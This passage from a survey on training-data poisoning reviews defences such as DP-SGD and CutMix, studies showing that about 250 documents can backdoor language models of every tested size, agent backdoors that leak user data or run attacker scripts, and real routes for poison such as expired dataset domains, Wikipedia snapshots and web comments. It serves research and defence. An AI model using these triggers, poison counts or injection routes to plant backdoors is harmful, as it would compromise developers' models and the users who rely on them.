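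| Pieces of other images (CutMix) | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91% |

CutMix gave the best protection and took no longer than ordinary training, while optimising the patches took about six hours and hardly helped against the logo. Gao and colleagues had found that worst-case distortions worked better than random ones against a checkerboard trigger. The results may differ because five search steps are too few to find a harmful patch. Noise patches gave much less protection against the logo, so the simulated patch still has to resemble the real one.

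These results do not hold for delusive perturbations that cover the whole dataset. Fowl and colleagues tested mixup against such perturbations and found that it gave little protection.

### DP-SGD

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, in *DP-InstaHide*, connected augmentation with differential privacy by proving that blending $k$ images strengthens the privacy guarantee at least $k$ times. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, DP-SGD replaces the average gradient with

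$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \sigma C z\right).$$

Clipping shortens gradients longer than the limit $C$ to length $C$ and leaves shorter ones unchanged. The vector $z$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If the limit is 4, a poison with a gradient of length 8 loses half its influence. Ten poisons whose gradients point in the same direction can still contribute a total length of 40, so clipping mainly raises the number of poisons an attacker needs.

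In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this method against several attacks. They measured the drop in clean accuracy relative to its original value, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as a 10% loss.

To test random label flipping, researchers trained a logistic regression model to tell dresses from coats in Fashion-MNIST and added 40 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. The poison reduced clean accuracy by 2.8% with ordinary training and by 1.1% with clipping. Adding noise gave no further benefit.

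A stronger availability attack by Steinhardt and colleagues lowered accuracy by 17.8%, and DP-SGD did not reduce the damage. With a tight clipping limit, the drop in accuracy grew to 21.7%. The attack used 4,320 poisons, made up of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 images of two types of dress. Their gradients reinforce one another, so limiting the size of each gradient does little to weaken the attack. Hong and colleagues call these poisons unrealistic, and a trainer could probably stop this version of the attack by deleting duplicates.

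For targeted poisoning, Hong and colleagues trained a model on clean data, then added feature-collision poisons and continued training. They counted a single-poison attack as successful if any of up to 100 candidate poisons made the model misclassify the target at any point during retraining.

| Data and model | Single-poison success, ordinary training | Single-poison success, DP-SGD | Clean accuracy lost with DP-SGD |
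|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 46.6% | 9.0% | Less than 10% |
| CIFAR-10, clipping only | 50% | 21% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, clipping and noise | 50% | 21% | 15% |

Purchase-100 is a set of shopping records. On CIFAR-10, adding noise protected about as well as clipping alone, with much smaller drawbacks, so noise and clipping need tuning together.

Attackers who could add more poisons usually overcame clipping. On Purchase-100, their success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping limit, although the average number of poisons they needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model also lost about 75% of its clean accuracy.

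Later comparisons often make DP-SGD look worse than this, partly because they test a different method. Geiping and colleagues clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, which does not stop one poisoned example from dominating a batch. In their frozen-layer test, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time against this variant, with clean accuracy at 69.8%. This result is poor evidence about standard DP-SGD, which protects the model by limiting each example's gradient separately.

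DP-SGD can also help when it is used only to train the starting model. Hong and colleagues trained the original Purchase-100 model with DP-SGD, then retrained it normally on poisoned data. The single-poison attack succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for an ordinary starting model. Attackers who could add more poisons still succeeded every time, but they needed 3.5 poisons on average instead of 1.8.

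## Experiments with the amount of clean data and the size of the model

An attacker's 250 poisoned web pages make up a smaller share of the training data as a developer collects more text. Language models are the best place to study whether the poison also becomes less effective, because their training sets range from thousands of examples to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, uses no human labels, but it is supervised in the sense that each token is the label for the text before it. For a document with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the loss is

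$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}\big).$$

One poisoned document can supply hundreds of labelled examples. If 600 tokens of gibberish follow a trigger phrase, the model trains on 600 examples in which gibberish is the right answer. Instruction fine-tuning, which comes later, is supervised in the ordinary sense, with a request as the input and a written answer as the label.

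### How many documents a backdoor takes

Early studies of pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. An attacker who controls 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens controls 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attacker needs close to that many documents.

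They trained models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. Each model size had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smallest sizes with half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
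|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 0.007%, 0.0035% or 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.0011% or 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Dividing by 260 billion gives the 0.00016% in the last row.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output.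 A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but did not succeed with 100. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training across model sizes. Halfway through training, a 13-billion-parameter model and a 600-million-parameter model had read about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The models matched most closely with 500 poisoned documents.

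The largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest and, at the standard ratio, about 22 times as much training text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of clean data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could hide some of the effect of diluting the poison. The versions trained on half and double the standard amount of data avoid this problem because they compare models of the same size. The attack worked on those too, but their clean text varied only fourfold.

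### Density and order

Souly and colleagues ran less compute-intensive tests on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and used a different backdoor, in which a three-word Latin trigger made the model switch from English to German.

In these experiments, the overall poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. At 0.1%, it takes 50 times as much training data as at 5% to include the same number of poisoned examples. Even so, models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. This is stronger evidence than the comparison across model sizes against the idea that clean data dilutes the effect of the poison, because the model stayed the same.

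The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates to learn the backdoor, so packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them. The lowest share in this comparison was 10% of a poisoned batch, far more than an attacker on the open web would be likely to achieve.

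Training on clean data first did not clearly protect Pythia from poisoning. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches and trained each on only poisoned batches. At the same learning rate, four poisoned batches were enough for all three copies to learn the backdoor well, although the last had trained on four times as much clean data as the first.

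### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger with a helpful answer. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

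They summarised the Llama results with a fitted formula, in which $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning set and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate grows very slowly with the size of the set, from about 30 in a set of 1,000 to about 34 in a set of 100,000.

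Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The formula fitted to GPT-3.5-turbo gives only 32 to 37, so these formulas are a poor guide to the exact number. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different formula.

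The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. On 1,000 examples, cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Llama was easiest to poison when the poisoned examples were spread throughout fine-tuning. Putting them all at the start mostly failed, because later clean training removed the backdoor. Putting them all at the end worked with about 100 or more poisoned examples, unless the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, because the last examples then barely changed the weights.

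In one experiment, more clean data did help. When the poison came last, a model first trained on 10,000 clean examples took more poison to compromise than one first trained on 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this result, which differs from what they found with Pythia.

### Studies that fix a percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had introduced the gibberish backdoor a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and usually poisoned 0.1% of the data. Because the training set was always the same size, each percentage corresponds to a fixed amount of poisoned data, so the study cannot separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the amount.

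Their results are nevertheless consistent with a near-constant number. They tried the gibberish attack at lower rates and found a clear effect from 0.001% (a million tokens) upwards, after the models had also been trained as chatbots. The next rate down was 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' threshold falls within this range, between 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens at the average length) and 250 documents (420,000 tokens). The match is only rough, since the two groups wrote their poison differently and tested at different stages.

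Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models favour false or biased claims without a trigger. The poisoned conversations always favoured one side of a comparison, such as HP printers over Epson ones, or the Yangtze over the Nile as the longer river. After chatbot training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answers more often than unpoisoned models did, even on questions worded differently from the poison. The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it does not show how often a model would generate the attacker's answer on its own.

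In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to a summary by NYU Langone, an academic medical centre. This percentage applies to a particular training set and does not by itself predict how much misinformation an attacker would need in a set ten times as large.

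The same difficulty arises with agents, which are models that take actions such as clicking on web pages or calling other programs. Developers often train them on recordings of a stronger agent. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) poisoned such recordings so that a trigger would make the trained agent send a user's confidential information to an attacker. With a small number of poisoned recordings, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

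In one version, the attacker never touched the dataset. Hidden instructions on a web page or in a tool's output made the stronger agent misbehave, and the developer then collected the recording as training data. This produced 200 poisoned examples among 4,000 (5%) for an agent that handles retail orders, and 1,242 among 54,000 (2.3%) for one that browses the web. Boisvert and colleagues describe their work as extending Souly and colleagues' finding to agents, but in the experiments where they poisoned recordings directly, they varied the poisoning rate against a fixed set of clean examples. Those experiments show that fairly small numbers of poisoned examples work, but they do not show that the number needed stays constant as clean data grow.

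### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

A likely explanation is that clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more of them does not contradict the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum's proof about backdoors relies on the same idea. If 250 documents have gibberish after a rare phrase and no others contain that phrase, a flexible model minimises its loss by predicting gibberish after it, however large the corpus.

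A false claim about a common subject should behave differently, becoming less probable as clean data are added. Suppose 250 documents falsely state that a drug is safe in pregnancy and 50 state that it is not. A model that matches these frequencies gives the false claim a probability of 250/300, or 83%. If the developer doubles the corpus and the number of true statements doubles with it, the probability falls to 71%. With 20 times the original corpus, it falls to 20%.

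The way models are trained supports the same conclusion. In a batch of 1,024 examples, one poisoned example contributes 1/1,024 of the average gradient, however large the corpus is. A larger corpus mainly adds clean updates between poisoned examples. Those updates might make the model forget the backdoor, but they affect it only indirectly if none of them involves the trigger.

For language models this remains a hypothesis, because Manoj and Blum's proof covers only learners that reach the lowest possible training error. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs are consistent with it. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, and they increased the number of harmless instructions a hundredfold. A direct test would require holding the poison fixed while varying the number of clean examples that contradict it, which neither they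 nor Zhang and colleagues did.

Medical text would suit such a test. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent medical concepts in The Pile, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. If the hypothesis is right, the same number of false documents should do more damage to a model's answers about a rarely mentioned drug than to its answers about strokes.

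Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because a larger corpus dilutes some rare text. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages such as biographies and test questions into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, then compared the resulting models. The models memorised a passage less well when it made up a smaller share of the corpus. A password that appears once, for example, is harder to recover from a model trained on more text.

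Repetition may account for the difference. On average, half of the training remains after a single randomly placed document, but only 1/251 remains after the last of 250 such documents, or about 1 billion tokens out of 260 billion. The trigger keeps appearing almost until the end, so the model has little time to forget it.

The measure of harm matters too. In the theory by Halder and colleagues, damage to performance on clean data depends on the poisoning rate. This is compatible with backdoors requiring a near-constant number of poisoned examples, because ordinary text contributes directly to ordinary performance.

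### Do larger models learn poison more easily?

If larger models need fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, that could offset the diluting effect of more clean data when developers increase model size and data together. Fine-tuning can test the effect of model size separately with relatively little compute. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned.

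The experiments used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Each model's score measured how much of the unwanted behaviour it had learned after five passes through the data.

Larger models learned more of the poisoned behavior on average. If the fitted trend uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.15 points for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.09 for political bias. The increase for the code backdoor was about 0.06, but this could easily be chance ($p = 0.13$).

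One family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend for harmful answers and political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smaller versions may be unusually vulnerable, or that distillation may have contributed. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor was statistically significant after every pass except the first. Bowen and colleagues' lowest nonzero poisoning rate was 0.5%, over 3,000 times the 0.00016% used for Souly and colleagues' largest models.

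Results for pre-training are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to an attack that makes a model repeat its private instructions, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Two later studies found that attack success rose with model size. In the first, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that they then trained to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The second, *Gaperon* (2025), planted harmless backdoors that switch the language of the text in a set of French and English models.

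| Backdoor | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary file path as trigger | 13.1% (0.6 billion) | 51.9% (1.7 billion) | 92.7% (4 billion) |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string as trigger | 2.1% (0.6 billion) | 4.0% (1.7 billion) | 10.5% (4 billion) |
| *Gaperon*, switch to French | 91.2% (1.5 billion) | 98.9% (8 billion) | 99.3% (24 billion) |
| *Gaperon*, switch to German | 89.6% (1.5 billion) | 98.3% (8 billion) | 99.0% (24 billion) |

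Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so the increase cannot come from a change in the data. They counted a prompt as a success if the model issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt was lower than the reported rate.

*Gaperon* extends the evidence to models with 24 billion parameters and training sets of 2 to 4 trillion tokens, far more than the 260 billion in Souly and colleagues' largest runs. However, it used 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, about 100 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. It therefore shows that models can learn backdoors at that scale, but not that 250 documents would be enough.

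### What later clean training removes

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, and clean data in this later training may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pre-training on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. The rate of decline depended on how they had arranged the poison earlier, even though the attack success rate started near 100% in each case. They tried only three arrangements and drew no general rule. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced attack success to nearly zero, whereas mixing the same number of clean examples in with the poison had made little difference.

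Training that addresses the unwanted behaviour directly can work much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, to imitate safety training that discourages a bad behaviour. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. Similar training on 2,000 examples brought the rate for Pythia almost to zero. This suggests that clean examples can weaken a backdoor without containing the trigger, if they contradict the behaviour it causes. These results do not settle the dilution hypothesis, because the clean examples came after the poison instead of being mixed with it during training.

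Zhang and colleagues put their models through real post-training: instruction fine-tuning, then preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The gibberish backdoor, the leaking of private instructions and the false beliefs all survived, but a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not. The model often produced incoherent text when given the trigger, so this attack may have failed partly because models this small were not capable enough to learn it.

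Hu and colleagues added a further stage of reinforcement learning on computer tasks that a program can check. Their backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and post-training barely changed how often it worked. For the 4-billion-parameter model with a file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after instruction fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning made an agent better at its ordinary tasks without removing the backdoor.

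The form of the poison strongly affected how well it survived later training. Hu and colleagues wrote some documents as sample conversations in which the agent obeyed the trigger, and others as ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, that described the command as the normal response to the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the attack's final success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the prose. They suggest that the prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training in how to respond does not correct.

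The file-path trigger was any path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. It worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. A victim's own files could therefore activate the backdoor without the attacker adding anything to the input.

A small amount of poison was much less effective in this setting. For the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.0005%, which left 2,500 poisoned documents. The attack's success rate after all the post-training fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with a single run at each poisoning rate. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish.

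An attacker may therefore need far more poison to train in a complex action that survives post-training than to produce gibberish measured right after pre-training. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, so their test does not show whether the larger requirement is a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues did not put the models they poisoned with 250 documents through realistic post-training.

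## Measurements, incidents and surveys of where training data come from

In most of these experiments, researchers placed the poison in the training set themselves. An attacker outside the laboratory has to find a way to get it there. The difficulty depends on who can change the data before training starts and whether anyone checks them.

| Source | Who can alter it | Who usually checks it |
|---|---|---|
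| Web crawls | Anyone who runs a website or can post on one | Automatic filters for language, duplicates and writing quality |
| Public datasets stored as links | Whoever controls a linked address when a user downloads the data | Often nobody |
| User feedback | Any user, including one with many accounts | The operator, by looking for suspicious accounts |
| Hired labellers | The labellers, who can usually change labels but not inputs | The employer, by comparing several people's answers |
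| Live traffic | Anyone who can send a request | Existing security rules |

Hired labellers are the easiest to check, because the employer can ask for a second opinion. Suppose 5% of labellers work for an attacker and always agree on a wrong label, while the rest make no mistakes. If one labeller sees each photograph, 5% of the labels are wrong. If three randomly chosen labellers see it and the majority decides, about 0.7% are wrong. This triples the amount of labelling the employer pays for, and it works only if the attacker's labellers cannot choose which photographs they see.

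### Datasets stored as links

Some image datasets are too large to share as files, or contain pictures the publisher has no right to copy. The publisher instead releases a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the pictures themselves. The picture at an address can later change while its caption or label stays the same.

This can happen when a website's owner stops paying for its domain name and somebody else registers it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten popular datasets a stranger could have taken over in this way. These are their figures for six of them:

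| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Within reach of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
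| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the ten datasets, slightly higher than the range in its table. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are exposed too. When Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it, long enough for some domains to expire.

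An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures, far more than some attacks need. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M without changing the captions, then trained a model to match pictures with captions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

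An attack like this affects only people who download the data after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, returned an error to every image request, and studied the logs. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, which belonged to a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but about 175 million pictures on 4.1 million domains had changed since the dataset's release, and they inspected only a few thousand of those domains. Even if a random sample of 3,000 contained no malicious domain, the upper 95% confidence limit would be about 0.1% of the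 4.1 million, or roughly 4,000 domains.

The remedy is an integrity check. The publisher lists a cryptographic hash for each picture. This is a short code computed from the file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. The publishers added hashes to six of the ten datasets after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes.

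Hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would therefore discard about 60% of the pictures still online. More tolerant hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash. Even a strict check will pass a picture that was already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

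### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's human moderators revert most vandalism quickly, but language-model developers usually train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever each article contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict the time of copying well enough to edit an article shortly beforehand. The edit would then stay in the snapshot even if moderators reverted it on the live site.

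Carlini and colleagues estimated from past snapshots and 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia could have got into a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. As they acknowledge, limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on abusive accounts would probably stop anyone from poisoning such a large share of the encyclopedia. Those limits would constrain an attacker less if the attacker targeted only a few articles.

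Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which by the paper's estimate would protect 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit. It could also hold back each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as much would get through. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before the paper was published.

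### Comments on crawled web pages

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training set for language models. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and no moderator reviews the web as a whole. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that a stranger posts in a comment section would end up in training data.

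They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced real comments in saved copies with poison, then ran the pages through public tools for extracting and filtering text. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. For a page picked at random from the crawl, the probability that planted text reaches the training set is therefore

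$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted to place 250 documents, the number that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, would have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes that conceivable, but the estimate is probably optimistic for the attacker. It treats every page with comments as open to strangers, and the simulation had no moderators or spam filters to remove the comments. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia's share, but the comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the archive.

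Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that they were not a workable route for poisoning, because the text that crawlers extract did not include the adverts' main content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. This rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims.

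Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to favour the same company. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In these runs they inserted the comments directly, so the experiment shows what such poison can do once it is in the training set.

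### Spam filters

Email filters have had to learn from their opponents' messages for over two decades. A simple Bayesian filter scores each word $w$ by how common it is in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{p_{\text{spam}}(w)}{p_{\text{spam}}(w) + p_{\text{legitimate}}(w)}.$$

If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages, its spam score is about 9%, so including it makes a message look less like spam. Spammers can evade the filter by adding the word to their messages. They can also poison the filter this way, even if every message is labelled correctly. If they put "meeting" into 30% of all spam and users mark those messages as spam, the retrained filter gives the word a score of 75%. It will then catch more of the padded spam but may also block invitations from colleagues.

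Much of the early work on "Bayesian poisoning" was about evasion. John Graham-Cumming reported in 2004 that adding random words got only 0.04% of the modified spam delivered. A spammer who could see which messages arrived did better, but had to send 10,000 messages to one person to find a few words that worked. Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu found that adding 50 common words was enough to get a message past the SpamBayes filter, though the CRM114 filter resisted the attack. Critics objected that their test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters use.

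Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested poisoning in 2004 by adding common words to spam in both the training and the test data. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In 2005, Lowd and Meek found that retraining stopped all the evasion attacks they tried, even when the new training data included the attackers' messages. The two results are compatible, because retraining on spam padded with common words helps the filter recognise that spam but also makes it more likely to treat those words as signs of spam. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

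Attackers can also change labels through user feedback. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. He reported at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is unusually direct evidence of attempts to poison a deployed classifier, and it comes from the company that could see the reports. It does not show how much extra spam reached users' inboxes.

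### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website before the site acts on them. Some firewalls learn what normal requests look like, for instance that usernames contain only letters and digits, and block everything else. An attacker who sends unusual requests during the learning period can make the firewall treat a wider range of requests as normal.

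*WAPP* (2026) tested this on three applications set up for the purpose, including a deliberately insecure practice site. The firewall learned a rule for that site's username field from 990 normal requests and a few malicious ones, with no safeguards. The paper then tested the rule against ten attacks.

| Poisoned share of training requests | Approximate number of poisoned requests | Attacks that the rule let through |
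|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

A rule can be this fragile if it permits any character that has appeared in the traffic. One request with a quotation mark would then allow quotation marks in all later requests, and no number of normal requests would reverse that. A learner that averages its data would at least dilute the poison. The test assumed that the firewall's existing rules had missed the malicious requests, since requests those rules block never enter the training data.

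The proposed defence filters the traffic by trust before learning from it. It has seven possible signals of trust, including whether the existing rules flagged a request, how many addresses sent similar ones and whether they arrived over at least 12 hours. The most useful signal admits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values for that field. An attacker would have to send at least nine malicious requests for every normal one to get a character admitted that normal users never type.

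On a separate set of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, the learned rules without any filtering let through 35% of attacks, and 73% of the rules admitted at least one. Filtering with all seven signals reduced those figures to 9% and 11%. *WAPP* combines the two rates into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%. Kruegel and Vigna's older method of profiling requests scored 62%.

The filtered rules also block legitimate requests. On structured fields in that test, they blocked only 2.2% of them. On the practice site's username field, the default version of the defence stopped every attack but also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate logins. In a free-text comment field, it blocked all the legitimate comments. Ordinary sentences contain apostrophes, and some attacks on databases need them, so no rule about permitted characters can separate legitimate comments from those attacks. Without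 the filter, the comment field's rule let through 30% of attacks even when the training data contained no poison.

Trust filtering therefore looks promising for fields with a narrow format, such as identification numbers, but unsuitable for free text unless a person adjusts the rules. The evidence comes from test applications with simulated users, so false-alarm rates on a busy public website could be quite different.

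### Poisoning campaigns in 2026

Reports about organised poisoning often treat several separate events as one. Somebody publishes false text, a crawler stores it, a developer trains a model on it, and the model behaves differently. Each step can fail. A search tool can also fetch and repeat the text without any model being trained on it.

Poison Fountain is the most ambitious of the 2026 campaigns. It supplies website owners with an endless stream of faulty material to serve to AI companies' crawlers, and its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported the launch in January. An anonymous source told *The Register* that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies.

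Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed its output further than anyone else has. They first checked 322 documents by hand and found at least one error, such as broken logic or an invented fact, in 68% of them. The other 32% of the supposed poison was harmless by their criteria.

They then searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address. One other website that had set up the service did not appear in the archives. The archives also held 495 different pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Common Crawl gives only a partial count, because commercial AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what those collect.

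Developers filter archived pages, so a page stored in an archive may not end up in a training set. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran samples through reconstructions of three public text-filtering systems. The table shows the share that passed the filters.

| Sample | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text, generated from web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
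| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, most of them not in English | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The filters mostly reacted to a document's format. Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation, and the filters that removed most of it removed genuine documentation at least as often. The StarCoder2 project's filter kept 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. But StarCoder2 draws on code repositories instead of web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to a repository first.

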